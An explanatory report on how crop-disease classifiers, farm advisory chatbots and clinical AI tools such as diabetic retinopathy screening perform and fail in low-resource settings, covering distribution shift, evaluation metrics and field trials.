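# Agricultural and health advisory AI in low-resource settings: how deployments fail and what the failures show

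## Who uses these systems, and why the advice is hard to check

Agricultural and health advisory AI software takes a picture or description of a sick crop, animal or person and returns a probable diagnosis, a recommended treatment or a warning. Governments, charities and companies now run it in low-resource settings, where there are few trained experts, little money and weak infrastructure for the service. Users there include patients asking about their own symptoms and smallholders, who farm a small plot (usually under two hectares) mostly with family labour. Community health workers and clinical officers also use it. Community health workers are local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients. Clinical officers are mid-level clinicians who in Kenya hold a three-year diploma and run most primary care consultations.

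Most tools in this field are purpose-built for one sector and one group of users, usually with curated local content. Those users can also ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which answers anyone on any subject.

### Photographs, questions and clinic records

A photograph classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a named leaf disease or a nutrient deficiency. Plantix, a free phone app, is among the largest. A farmer photographs a damaged plant and gets a diagnosis and suggested treatments within seconds. The app's operator reports 40 million downloads, with 8 million active users and more than 20 million new photographs a year. *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, puts the app's capacity at 250,000 images a day, which would otherwise take hundreds of full-time agronomists.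 In clinics, similar software reads medical images, and its user is more often a nurse or technician than the patient.

Advisory chatbots take questions in ordinary language. The current ones use a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text, to compose the answers. FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is a well-documented example. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* puts FarmerChat's reach in June 2026 at more than 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers, in 16 languages across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe. Devex, a news outlet on international development, describes it as a tool for people with low literacy, who can speak, type or send a picture. Women make up about 45% of its Indian users, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Digital Green's *FarmerChat*, which gives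 earlier figures, reports that 73% of users were getting digital advice for the first time, so many had no other app to compare it with.

State governments also run such chatbots. Farmers downloaded MahaVISTAAR, run by the Indian state of Maharashtra, more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). MahaVISTAAR searches material from research institutes and government and shows farmers the source of each answer.

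Decision support inside medical records works without the user asking a question. The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health built AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinical officer's notes during the visit. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a green signal means the software found no problem, a yellow one offers guidance on a small problem, and a red one pops up for a critical concern. The version NPR describes used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI, a partner in an earlier study of the tool, stresses that the clinician stays in control throughout.

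*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which about half of 103 clinical officers, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had the tool. Plantix has far more users, but funding for health AI is arriving. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda.

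These products overlap. Digital Green's FarmerChat accepts photographs, and Plantix lists Digital Green as a customer for its diagnostic software, so a farmer may use a classifier inside a chatbot without knowing it.

All of them face distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A classifier trained on photos of sharp, well-lit leaves will be given blurred photos taken in the shade. In health, the difference is between countries. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most of the training data for LLMs come from high-income health systems, which may leave the models poorly suited to local diseases, note-taking styles and shortages. A user in Nairobi cannot detect this mismatch from the answer, because the prose is equally fluent whether or not the model suits local conditions.

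### What it means that users cannot verify the advice

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot which herbicide to spray on young maize, and it names a product and a dose. She has no agronomist to call, and her neighbours have never used the product. Two weeks later the weeds are still standing and some of the maize has turned yellow. The advice may have been wrong, but rain within hours of spraying can wash a herbicide off, the bottle may have been diluted before she bought it, and maize also turns yellow from waterlogging or lack of nitrogen. Even after harvest, she won't know how many bags she would have had with a different spray.

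A programmer who asks an assistant for code can check the answer much more easily than a farmer can. She can run the code within a minute, read the error message and ask again, and she loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. Some faults, notoriously security holes, get past this check, but many ordinary mistakes show up before they do any damage. A farmer can fully test advice only by trying it in the field, which she can do once a season, and she risks her family's food or income each time.

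Users cannot verify advice in the sense that, with the skills, people and time available to them, they have no reliable way to tell a wrong answer from a right one before they act on it, and often no way afterwards either. Lack of expertise is only part of the reason. A farmer with thirty seasons of experience has better knowledge of her soil than any model provides, but the risk of a new practice depends on the plot and the other inputs used. The research network J-PAL notes in its work on farm advice that this makes results on one's own land hard to predict without reliable information.

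Health advice is hard to check partly because many of the fevers and coughs seen in primary care clear up by themselves. A patient who got a needless antibiotic recovers anyway, and both patient and clinician credit the drug. In the Kenyan trial, 60% of patients had a febrile or infectious illness, and Agweyu and colleagues recorded treatment failure within 14 days in only 2.0% of the patients whose clinical officers worked without the AI. A clinician who judged herself by how her patients fared would conclude that nearly all her decisions were right.

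A clinician also sees too few patients to tell whether the tool changes how often such failures occur. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses the tool, also told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. At six patients an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the team would need more than eleven years to see 139,000 patients, and it would still have no comparison group.

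Some advice is easier to check, though, as Njeri's own case shows. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, which looked to her like a cold. A yellow box in the software advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri had the instrument and the training to make the check on the spot. Advising a non-specialist to make a check like this is much safer than giving them a drug name and a dose. But clinical officers often decide without access to a senior colleague, as Agweyu and colleagues report. A check that needs a laboratory or a scan may also be unavailable.

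A user who cannot tell good advice from bad can follow a system's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine automation bias. Warning users to be sceptical of everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, because it does not help them identify which advice is wrong.

### The advice people would get otherwise

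Before such apps, most of this advice came from a small number of people. Agricultural extension is the public service that advises farmers, and its agents work for governments or charities. Most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, puts the ratio at about 1 to 1,150 in India and 1 to 5,000 in Kenya, where county governments employ 3,000 to 5,000 active officers.

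India's ratio of extension agents to farmers is uncertain. In *Public Agricultural Extension under Strain and Its Hidden Opportunity Cost*, Meera and Sulaiman report that 91,288 of 143,863 posts in the departments of agriculture are filled, for 146.5 million farm holdings, or about 1,600 holdings per filled post. They also cite a current estimate worse than 1 to 5,000. The two estimates evidently count different staff, but both fall short of the recommended norms, which range from one agent per 400 farmers in hilly areas to one per 1,000 in rain-fed areas. Agents also spend much of their time on subsidy paperwork, beneficiary checks and data entry, so even a good ratio would overstate how much advice is available to farmers.

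The number of households the agents reach is a better guide. Meera and Sulaiman report from national surveys that the share of Indian farm households getting technical support from extension workers or the government's district extension agency fell from 6.2% in the main 2012–13 season to 3.1% in the main 2018–19 season. Pethe gives 10% for India, but the survey data behind that figure cover only five states of the Indo-Gangetic plain, and most of the contact in them was with veterinary departments. Pethe also notes that government officers are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare.

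Farmers fill this gap with advice from neighbours and from the dealers who sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide. In those five states, about a third of farm households took advice from dealers in 2018–19. A dealer is close by, knows the district's pests and may sell on credit. But as Pethe points out, he has a conflict of interest because he earns his living from what he recommends. If he tells a farmer that a crop needs no spray, he makes no sale.

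An app can have the same conflict of interest. Plantix is free to farmers and earns part of its income by selling companies space to show their products on the farmer's screen when a diagnosis confirms the problem. In India the app also includes a marketplace for chemicals, according to *Plantix Crop Doctor*, an entry in a catalogue by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). This does not show that the app's diagnoses favour advertisers' products, but the incentive is similar to the dealer's, and farmers are no better able to spot its effects.

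In health, the shortage is of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agweyu and colleagues, who give those figures, also report that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had reached the health system but received poor care, so access is only part of the problem.

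Human experts with nothing to gain from their advice also make mistakes. J-PAL's *Agricultural information and extension services* (2018) reports that Kenya's agriculture ministry set its fertiliser recommendations to produce the largest harvest, although farmers would have made the most profit with much less fertiliser. In Bali, seaweed farmers would have earned less by following the recommendations of a charity's extension programme than by using their own methods.

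Whether an advisory system has failed depends on what its users would have done without it. Comparing a system with that alternative, rather than with the best expert, is a status-quo comparison. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 farmers have a diseased crop and an app gives 70% of them the right treatment. Without it, 100 would have seen an extension agent who is right 90% of the time, and 900 would have relied on guesswork and the dealer's advice, which together are right 40% of the time. With the app, the first group gets 20 fewer correct treatments and the second gets 270 more. An agronomist who reviewed the app's 300 wrong answers would call it a failure, and it is a failure for the 100 farmers who would otherwise have seen the agent.

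The sum leaves out how bad each mistake is. A farmer who gets no advice may do nothing and lose part of a crop, while one who gets confident but wrong advice may borrow money, buy the wrong chemical and lose the crop anyway. The sum also treats errors as independent, but a fault in a widely used model reaches every district in the same week, whereas a bad dealer misleads one village. The alternative to the software can also change once the software arrives. Suresh's *Streamlining Public Agricultural Extension in India* describes growing calls in policy circles to cut extension staff, partly because information technology has spread. If those staff are cut, an app that was evaluated as a supplement can become the only source of advice left.

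Cost favors the use of AI. Rural Voice puts in-person advice at up to 3,300 rupees (about $35) per farmer a year and FarmerChat at 33 rupees. The World Bank starts from a baseline of about $5 per farmer, with the cost falling to under $1 when AI and human advisers work together. The size of the saving is uncertain because the two baselines are so far apart, but on either one, a chatbot is affordable for a ministry that could never pay for an agent for every 400 farmers.

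### Six steps from question to record

Advice passes through six steps between the sick plant or patient and the operator's statistics, and it can go wrong at any of them.

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A farmer sends a photograph or a spoken question; a clinical officer types notes | Blurred image, misheard crop name, missing symptom |
| Model | The software classifies the image or composes a text | Distribution shift; hallucination, a statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support |
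| Advice | The user receives a diagnosis, a dose or an alert | Correct in general, but unclear, unaffordable or unavailable locally |
| Decision | The user follows the advice, adapts it or ignores it | Over-reliance or under-reliance |
| Outcome | The crop or the patient recovers, or does not | Good advice changes nothing; luck hides bad advice |
| Operator's records | The operator logs questions, answers and ratings | The outcome never reaches the log |

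In Pethe's example, a Kenyan farmer speaks to a chat app in Kikuyu and sends a picture of her maize. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray that she can't afford. A test of diagnostic accuracy would count this as a success, even though her field is no better off.

Operators know far more about the advice they deliver than about what happens after users receive it. Digital Green counts farmers reached and answers delivered, and it also publishes a figure for how many active users apply the advice. Even the simple counts depend on what is included. Devex reports over 10 million FarmerChat queries, while Digital Green's own June 2026 figure is 8 million answers. Neither number separates right answers from wrong ones. A farmer who loses her maize after bad advice has little reason to report it, and unless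 someone follows up, the operator cannot tell her question in the log from one whose answer saved a crop.

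## Crop disease diagnosis from photographs

### From labelled leaves to a diagnosis

Most published crop disease classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image to pick out edges, colours and textures, then combine these into larger patterns. To train one, researchers need thousands of leaf photographs that experts have labelled with the crop and the disease. The most studied collection, PlantVillage, dates from 2015 and holds about 54,000 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "potato late blight" and "peach healthy".

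During training, the program shrinks each photograph to a small grid of pixels, and the network computes a score for each of the 38 classes. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the leaf has late blight, the loss is about 0.1 when the network gave late blight a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave a probability of 0.1. The program adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with more photographs. After a few dozen passes through the collection, researchers test the network on photographs they held back.

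Because the probabilities cover a fixed list of classes, a network with no class for zinc deficiency will still give a zinc-deficient leaf one of its 38 labels. The loss also depends only on the label, so the network can lower it by using anything in the pictures that correlates with the label, whether a brown lesion or the shade of the table under the leaf.

### How a model can score 99% without learning the disease

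PlantVillage's photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested whether a model could predict the class from these plain backgrounds alone. Noyan trained a simple model on only eight pixels from each photograph, at the corners and the midpoints of the sides. The model's predictions were correct 49.0% of the time, against 2.6% for random guessing. A model trained on the same eight pixel positions in pictures of handwritten digits was correct 11.7% of the time, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

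Noyan's explanation is capture bias, the traces that the camera, the light and the photographer's habits leave in a picture. Suppose a team photographs all its leaves with tomato leaf mould on one cloudy afternoon and all its healthy tomato leaves on a sunny morning. The grey backdrop will have a slightly different tint in each batch, so a model can tell sick leaves from healthy ones by tint alone. Uniform lighting makes this easier, because the tint hardly varies within a batch. Randomly splitting the photographs into training and test sets doesn't expose the problem, since both sets contain pictures from both sessions.

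Near-duplicates inflate scores too. PlantVillage often has several photographs of the same leaf from different angles, and if one is in the training set and another in the test set, the network only has to recognise a leaf it has already seen. The best-known PlantVillage experiment kept such photographs together, but the researchers knew which pictures showed the same leaf for only 41,112 of the 54,306. The problem persists in newer collections. *CropCop* (2026) audited 117,546 plant images and found 8,672 duplicate relationships, 3,233 of them between images in different parts of the data split.

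Some datasets store weather or sensor readings with each picture, and these readings can identify the recording session. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) found that, in one published split, 91.9% of the test images had exactly the same series of readings as at least one training image. On that split, a timestamp was enough to match the original model's reported score without the photographs.

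### When the pictures change and when the diseases change

On a farm, leaves overlap, the sun casts hard shadows, and soil or fingers get into the frame, all of which change how the same disease looks in a photograph. An app can reject a poor photograph and prompt the user to take another, but rejections also cause problems, as nurses in Thai clinics found when software rejected many of their retinal images.

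Diseases can also be more or less common on a farm than in the training collection, even if every photograph from the farm looks just like a training photograph. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained models on PlantVillage photographs of potato leaves: 1,000 with early blight, 1,000 with late blight and 152 healthy. That means 93% of the leaves are diseased, a rate that would be disastrous in a real field.

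The share of a classifier's alarms that are right depends on how common the disease is. A hypothetical classifier flags 90% of diseased leaves and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 leaves of which half are diseased, it flags 450 diseased and 50 healthy leaves, so 90% of its alarms are right. In a field where only 50 of 1,000 leaves are diseased, it flags 45 diseased and 95 healthy leaves, so only 32% of its alarms are right. A farmer who sprays at every alarm in that field wastes most of the spray, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases.

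Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 90% in both fields and so hides the difference. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of diseased leaves that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 for the disease falls from 90% to 47%. With many classes, researchers usually average the F1 scores of all the classes. This average, called "macro F1", counts a rare disease as much as a common one. Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, assembled 1,366 labelled peach leaves in six classes, of which 951 were healthy. A program that labelled every leaf healthy would be right 70% of the time, but its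 macro F1 would be 14%.

Adjusting a model to new photographs can make it less accurate when disease frequencies have also changed. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, moved models between three collections of rice photographs and tried a standard adjustment, which uses the new photographs to recompute the averages a network uses to rescale its internal signals. With ResNet50, a common network, the adjustment lowered macro F1 in all six transfers, by 12 points on average. Across the networks tested, the harm tended to be larger where the two collections differed more in how common each disease was.

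### From the laboratory to the field

In a classic study, *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a model that reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out PlantVillage photographs but only 31.4% on 121 images from online sources such as agricultural extension services. Telling the model which crop was pictured, which any farmer could do, raised accuracy to 47.9%. That is well above chance, but it would still give more than half of users the wrong answer.

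Newer networks have not closed this gap. The usual test set is PlantDoc, about 2,600 images with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained a widely used network, small enough to run on a phone, that scored 99.77% on PlantVillage and 28.57% on 252 PlantDoc images. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026), disease F1, a stricter measure than accuracy here, fell from 98.91% on PlantVillage to 11.46% on PlantDoc. The model often failed to recognise even the crop, with a crop F1 of 23%. A model trained on PlantDoc and tested on PlantVillage did better, at 32%, so training on messy pictures carries over to clean ones better than the reverse.

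Mohanty and colleagues expected that more data, and more varied data, would be enough to raise the field score substantially. Noyan objected that adding to a biased collection may not help and can introduce new biases. Nalwanga and colleagues provide a partial test by pooling six collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania, a total of 167,427 photographs. With a model that first identifies the crop and then the disease, pooling raised F1 on PlantDoc from 13% to 40%. But the pool included PlantDoc's own training photographs, and the same kind of model trained on those roughly 2,000 pictures alone scored 58%. The other 165,000 photographs seem to have lowered the score, perhaps because PlantDoc made up less than 2% of the pool and the model had more diseases to choose from. The pooled model also scored only 55% to 63% on the Ghanaian, Ugandan and Tanzanian collections,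 although it had trained on pictures from each of them.

Performance drops less when the training pictures already resemble the field. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues trained 14 models on public photographs of peach leaves, many taken with smartphones in varied light, and tested them on leaves from a commercial orchard in Spain. Twelve did worse in the orchard, and the average loss was 21 points of macro F1. The model with the best public score fell from 85% to 55%, while one that had ranked in the middle held steady at 81%, so a developer who chose by public score would have missed a model that did much better in the orchard.

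Retraining on local leaves recovered much of the lost performance. With about 144 labelled leaves from the orchard, the best model reached a macro F1 of 93%. This is encouraging for anyone able to label a few hundred leaves per district, but the final test used fewer than 40 leaves, so two or three lucky predictions would change the figure noticeably. Two of the six original kinds of damage, bacterial spot and mites, never appeared in the orchard during the study, so the retrained model has not been tested on them there.

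### How much of the fall comes from the background

Ho-Lam and Nguyen looked for the cause with attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that push the network towards its answer. In every PlantDoc example they show, more than 80% of the highlighted weight lay off the leaf, even for healthy leaves that the network classified correctly. But they show only a handful of images, and the percentage depends on how the software outlines the leaf.

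Other evidence suggests that the models rely mainly on the leaf. Molhi (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, trained a network on 15 PlantVillage classes and tested it on original and altered pictures. It scored 98.97% on the originals, 96.62% when only the leaf remained and 23.58% when only the background remained. Paul's attention maps for 12 rice predictions showed no sign that the models relied on the edges of the picture, although the edge is only a rough stand-in for the background. Blacking out everything except the leaf raised Paul's average F1 between collections by 6.6 points, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

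The shortcut may be partly in the image of the leaf itself, which would explain these results together. The light that tints the backdrop also tints the leaf, and a camera slightly out of focus blurs both. Noyan predicted the class of each PlantVillage photograph from a single number measuring its blur, and was right 11.7% of the time with the background and 10.0% without it. A network can therefore identify the photo session from the leaf alone, so cropping or masking the pictures removes only the most visible part of the problem. The model that scored 31.4% in 2016 had been trained on leaves cut out of their backgrounds, and it had scored 99.2% on PlantVillage's own cut-outs.

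### What newer kinds of model recover

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others, so in principle they can relate a lesion to the rest of the image. Benabbas and colleagues tested them on 945 field photographs of potato leaves and found that they performed better than CNNs. Paul found no such advantage on rice, where a transformer averaged 45% macro F1 and the CNNs averaged 44% when tested on a different collection from the one used for training. Paul trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen transformer, and the two studies covered different crops and diseases, so it is unclear from these results whether the transformer design helps.

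Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP models match a photograph to the closest of several captions, while generative models write an answer. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) compared both types with CNNs on 16 crops and 65 combinations of crop and condition, keeping laboratory and field pictures separate.

| Type of model | Field F1 after training on laboratory pictures only | Field F1 after training on both | Field F1 after training on field pictures only |
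|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 4–6% | 70–75% | 73–79% |
| CLIP-type models | 11–14% | 73–75% | 76–77% |
| Generative models | 18–25% | 69–78% | 67–74% |

When trained only on laboratory pictures, the best generative model beat the best CNN by 18 points, but most of its answers to a farmer would still be wrong. Adding field pictures to the training set improved every type of model by around 50 points or more and almost erased the differences between them. A developer with a limited budget would gain more by spending it on field pictures and an agronomist to label them than on a new architecture.

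Mooraj and colleagues also tested models with no crop training, which is closer to what happens when a farmer sends a photograph to a general-purpose assistant. A CLIP model scored 14% across the 65 classes. The largest generative model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 67%, but it chose from only four answers, a shortlist that a farmer could not provide. The models behind leading chatbots are far larger and could score higher.

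### Nuru against extension agents and farmers

All these experiments compare a model with expert labels. A comparison with the status quo must also give the same test to the people who would otherwise make the diagnosis. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) ran such a comparison in East Africa in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*. Nuru is a free phone app that works offline. When the user points the camera at a cassava leaf, the app draws boxes around signs of cassava mosaic disease, cassava brown streak disease and cassava green mite damage. Its developers trained it on 2,756 leaf images from fields in coastal Tanzania, so it did not depend on PlantVillage's laboratory pictures.

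Ten cassava experts agreed on a diagnosis for each of 170 leaf photographs from a Tanzanian farm. Twenty researchers, 20 extension agents and 20 farmers then looked at the photographs for 15 seconds each and wrote down what they saw. Half of each group had earlier training in cassava diseases. The study team pointed phones running Nuru at the same pictures on a laptop screen.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
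|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension agents with training | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Extension agents without training | 32% |
| Farmers with training | 23% |
| Researchers without training | 21% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

Mrisho and colleagues' summary gives accuracies of 40–58% for extension agents and 18–31% for farmers, somewhat higher than these group averages, but the groups rank in the same order. The 2020 version of Nuru was 21 percentage points less accurate than a trained researcher and nearly three times as accurate as a trained farmer.

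The phone made a large difference at first. With identical pictures, the 2018 version scored 30% on one phone and 54% on another, a distribution shift caused only by the different camera. By 2020, scores across five phones ranged from 62% to 68%. The Tecno Camon CM was tested in both rounds and its score rose from 34% to 68%, so better software must explain much of the gain.

Several of the study's authors helped to develop Nuru, and experts from the same research institute labelled both the training images and the test photographs. Some of Nuru's advantage could come from having learned those experts' habits. But when Mrisho and colleagues checked two of the experts against laboratory virus tests on 75 plants, they were right about mosaic disease in 95% of plants and about brown streak in 81%. A greater weakness is that the test showed single leaves on a screen, whereas a farmer can walk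 around the plant, turn its leaves over and remember how it looked last week.

The team also tested Nuru on 50 living plants. When shown single leaves, it correctly diagnosed 59% of those from plants with mosaic disease, 56% from plants with mite damage and 21% from plants with brown streak. It failed most often on mild symptoms, although removing a diseased plant does the most good when the disease is caught early. Part of the problem was that brown streak shows mainly on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones, so a single leaf may have no symptoms. According to the study's summary, checking three upper and three lower leaves raised accuracy to 74–88%, but its detailed results give 93% for mosaic disease and mite damage and 73% for brown streak. The app now recommends checking six leaves.

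Checking six leaves also gives six chances of a false alarm. Nuru was right on 90% of leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf were enough to diagnose a plant as infected and the errors were independent, Nuru would misdiagnose 47% of healthy plants (1 − 0.9⁶). The study included only five healthy plants, too few to measure the actual rate. Growers control the two viruses by pulling up infected plants and taking cuttings from healthy ones, so they lose a healthy plant to a false alarm and replant a missed infection with the next season's cuttings.

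Using the Nuru app taught people little in the short run. In western Kenya, a training course raised extension agents' own scores from 35% to 50%, but two weeks of using Nuru raised them only from 49.9% to 50.5%. Farmers hardly improved even with the course. After two weeks of relying on Nuru, a user is therefore no better able to notice its mistakes.

Nuru has since spread, and people have used it to monitor cassava in 19 African countries, according to the Congo Basin Institute's *Using the Nuru app to detect diseases on cassava*. Later field results are less favorable than the 2020 study. In *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues gave phones and training to 30 extension agents in Tanzania and Zambia and reported in 2024 that both the app and the agents often misdiagnosed green mite damage. They proposed improving the model and training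 the agents further. For this pest, the app may have little or no advantage over the agents' own diagnoses, and a farmer who doubts its answer and asks the local agent may get a second wrong one. The treatment advice can also be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct.

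## Medical image screening in clinics

Photographs caused much of the trouble in the best-documented deployment of image screening in clinics, a Google model that screens for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand. This happened even though clinics have more control over their photographs than farmers do. The same few people take every picture with one camera in one room, so performance should drop less between laboratory and field than it does for crop classifiers.

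In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes who still see well, and refer those with signs of the disease to an eye doctor.

### Specialist-level accuracy on stored images

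Thailand had 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a 2019 validation study. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry nevertheless aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year.

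Nurses in local clinics took the photographs and checked them first. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but did not know how to judge its severity. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically took another week or two. Some nurses sent suspicious images by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to 10 weeks. Patients could already get an expert reading, so the software's main attraction was a result in less than 10 minutes.

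Google's team put the model's accuracy above 90% and called this "human specialist level". *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* had tested the model on 25,326 stored images from the national programme, all clear enough to grade. The test therefore could not show what happens to patients whose photographs are too dark to grade.

### What happened to the rejected photographs

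Google researchers visited 11 clinics in Thailand's Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months to watch nurses use the model and interview them. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists, gives a rejection rate of 8% to 39% for the Thai deployment.

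Some nurses retook the photograph or tried to edit it so that the software would accept it, which took time and often failed. Without an accepted photograph, they had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when they could see no sign of disease in the picture themselves. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections held up the queue. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. in a clinic that screened only 10 people in its first two hours.

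Rejecting poor images was justified because a blur or a dark patch can hide the small bleeds and leaks that mark retinopathy. A classifier without a quality check would still grade such an image, just as a crop classifier names a disease for any leaf. Suppose the software rejects 20 of 100 patients' images and one patient in ten has retinopathy. If poor images are equally common among the sick and the well, two of those 20 patients have the disease. Passing all 20 as healthy would miss two people who could lose their sight. Referring all 20 would send 18 on an unnecessary trip, costing each of them fares and lost wages. The software's accuracy doesn't reflect these costs, and it may even improve when the hardest images are excluded.

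Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the ungradable images alongside the patients' records and referred only the patients who seemed to need it. This saved patients time but took more from specialists, whose time the software was meant to save. The change saves time overall if a specialist can settle most cases in a minute.

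Better photographs of the retina would improve screening. Many clinics avoid the eye drops that widen the pupil because they blur a patient's vision for hours, but a small pupil in a bright room lets too little light reach the retina. In North India, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) sealed the windows of the screening rooms and sat each patient in the dark for at least two minutes before taking the picture (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*).

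Their trial also shows the opposite fault, in which the software rejects too few images. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four. Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had cataracts, a clouding of the lens that surgeons can usually correct. A low rejection rate looks good in a clinic's statistics and patients will prefer it on the day, but for the patients with cataracts, a referral over a "bad photograph" would have been worth the trip. Some journeys that look needless in a retinopathy study may therefore be useful.

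### The prospective study

In December 2018 Google and its Thai partners began a larger study, which followed patients from screening onward at nine primary care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients. The software gave its result on the spot, and a regional retina specialist then read every image as a safeguard (over-reading). A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

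Accuracy mixes up two kinds of error that matter very differently to a patient. Medical researchers therefore report:

- **Sensitivity**, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (the same thing as recall).
- **Specificity**, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.
- **Positive predictive value** (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the disease (the same thing as precision).

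For vision-threatening retinopathy, the software did at least as well as the specialists who checked it.

| | Software | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Only the difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more patients found for every 100 who have the disease.

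The two studies ran side by side, and the prospective one finished in March 2020, so its results do not show a recovery even though they appeared two years after the account of rejected images and waiting patients. The procedure for ungradable images changed along the way, but the high accuracy and the trouble in the clinics belong to the same deployment. Both findings can be right, because accuracy does not measure how many patients went home without a result. Referrals went to 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

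In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the software was compared with retina specialists, who are not the Thai programme's usual graders. The software's advantage over ordinary practice could therefore be larger than the table shows. They also warn that a cheaper arrangement, in which the usual graders check the software, might have a lower specificity than the study reports.

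### How far over-reading protects patients

Over-reading works when the second reader catches the first reader's errors. The software missed 8.6% of the patients with vision-threatening disease, and the specialists missed 15.2%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1.3% of these patients (0.086 × 0.152). In practice both will miss more than that, because faint lesions are hard for either to detect. Referring every patient whom either reader flags also increases false alarms. On the same assumption, specificity would fall from about 95% to 91%.

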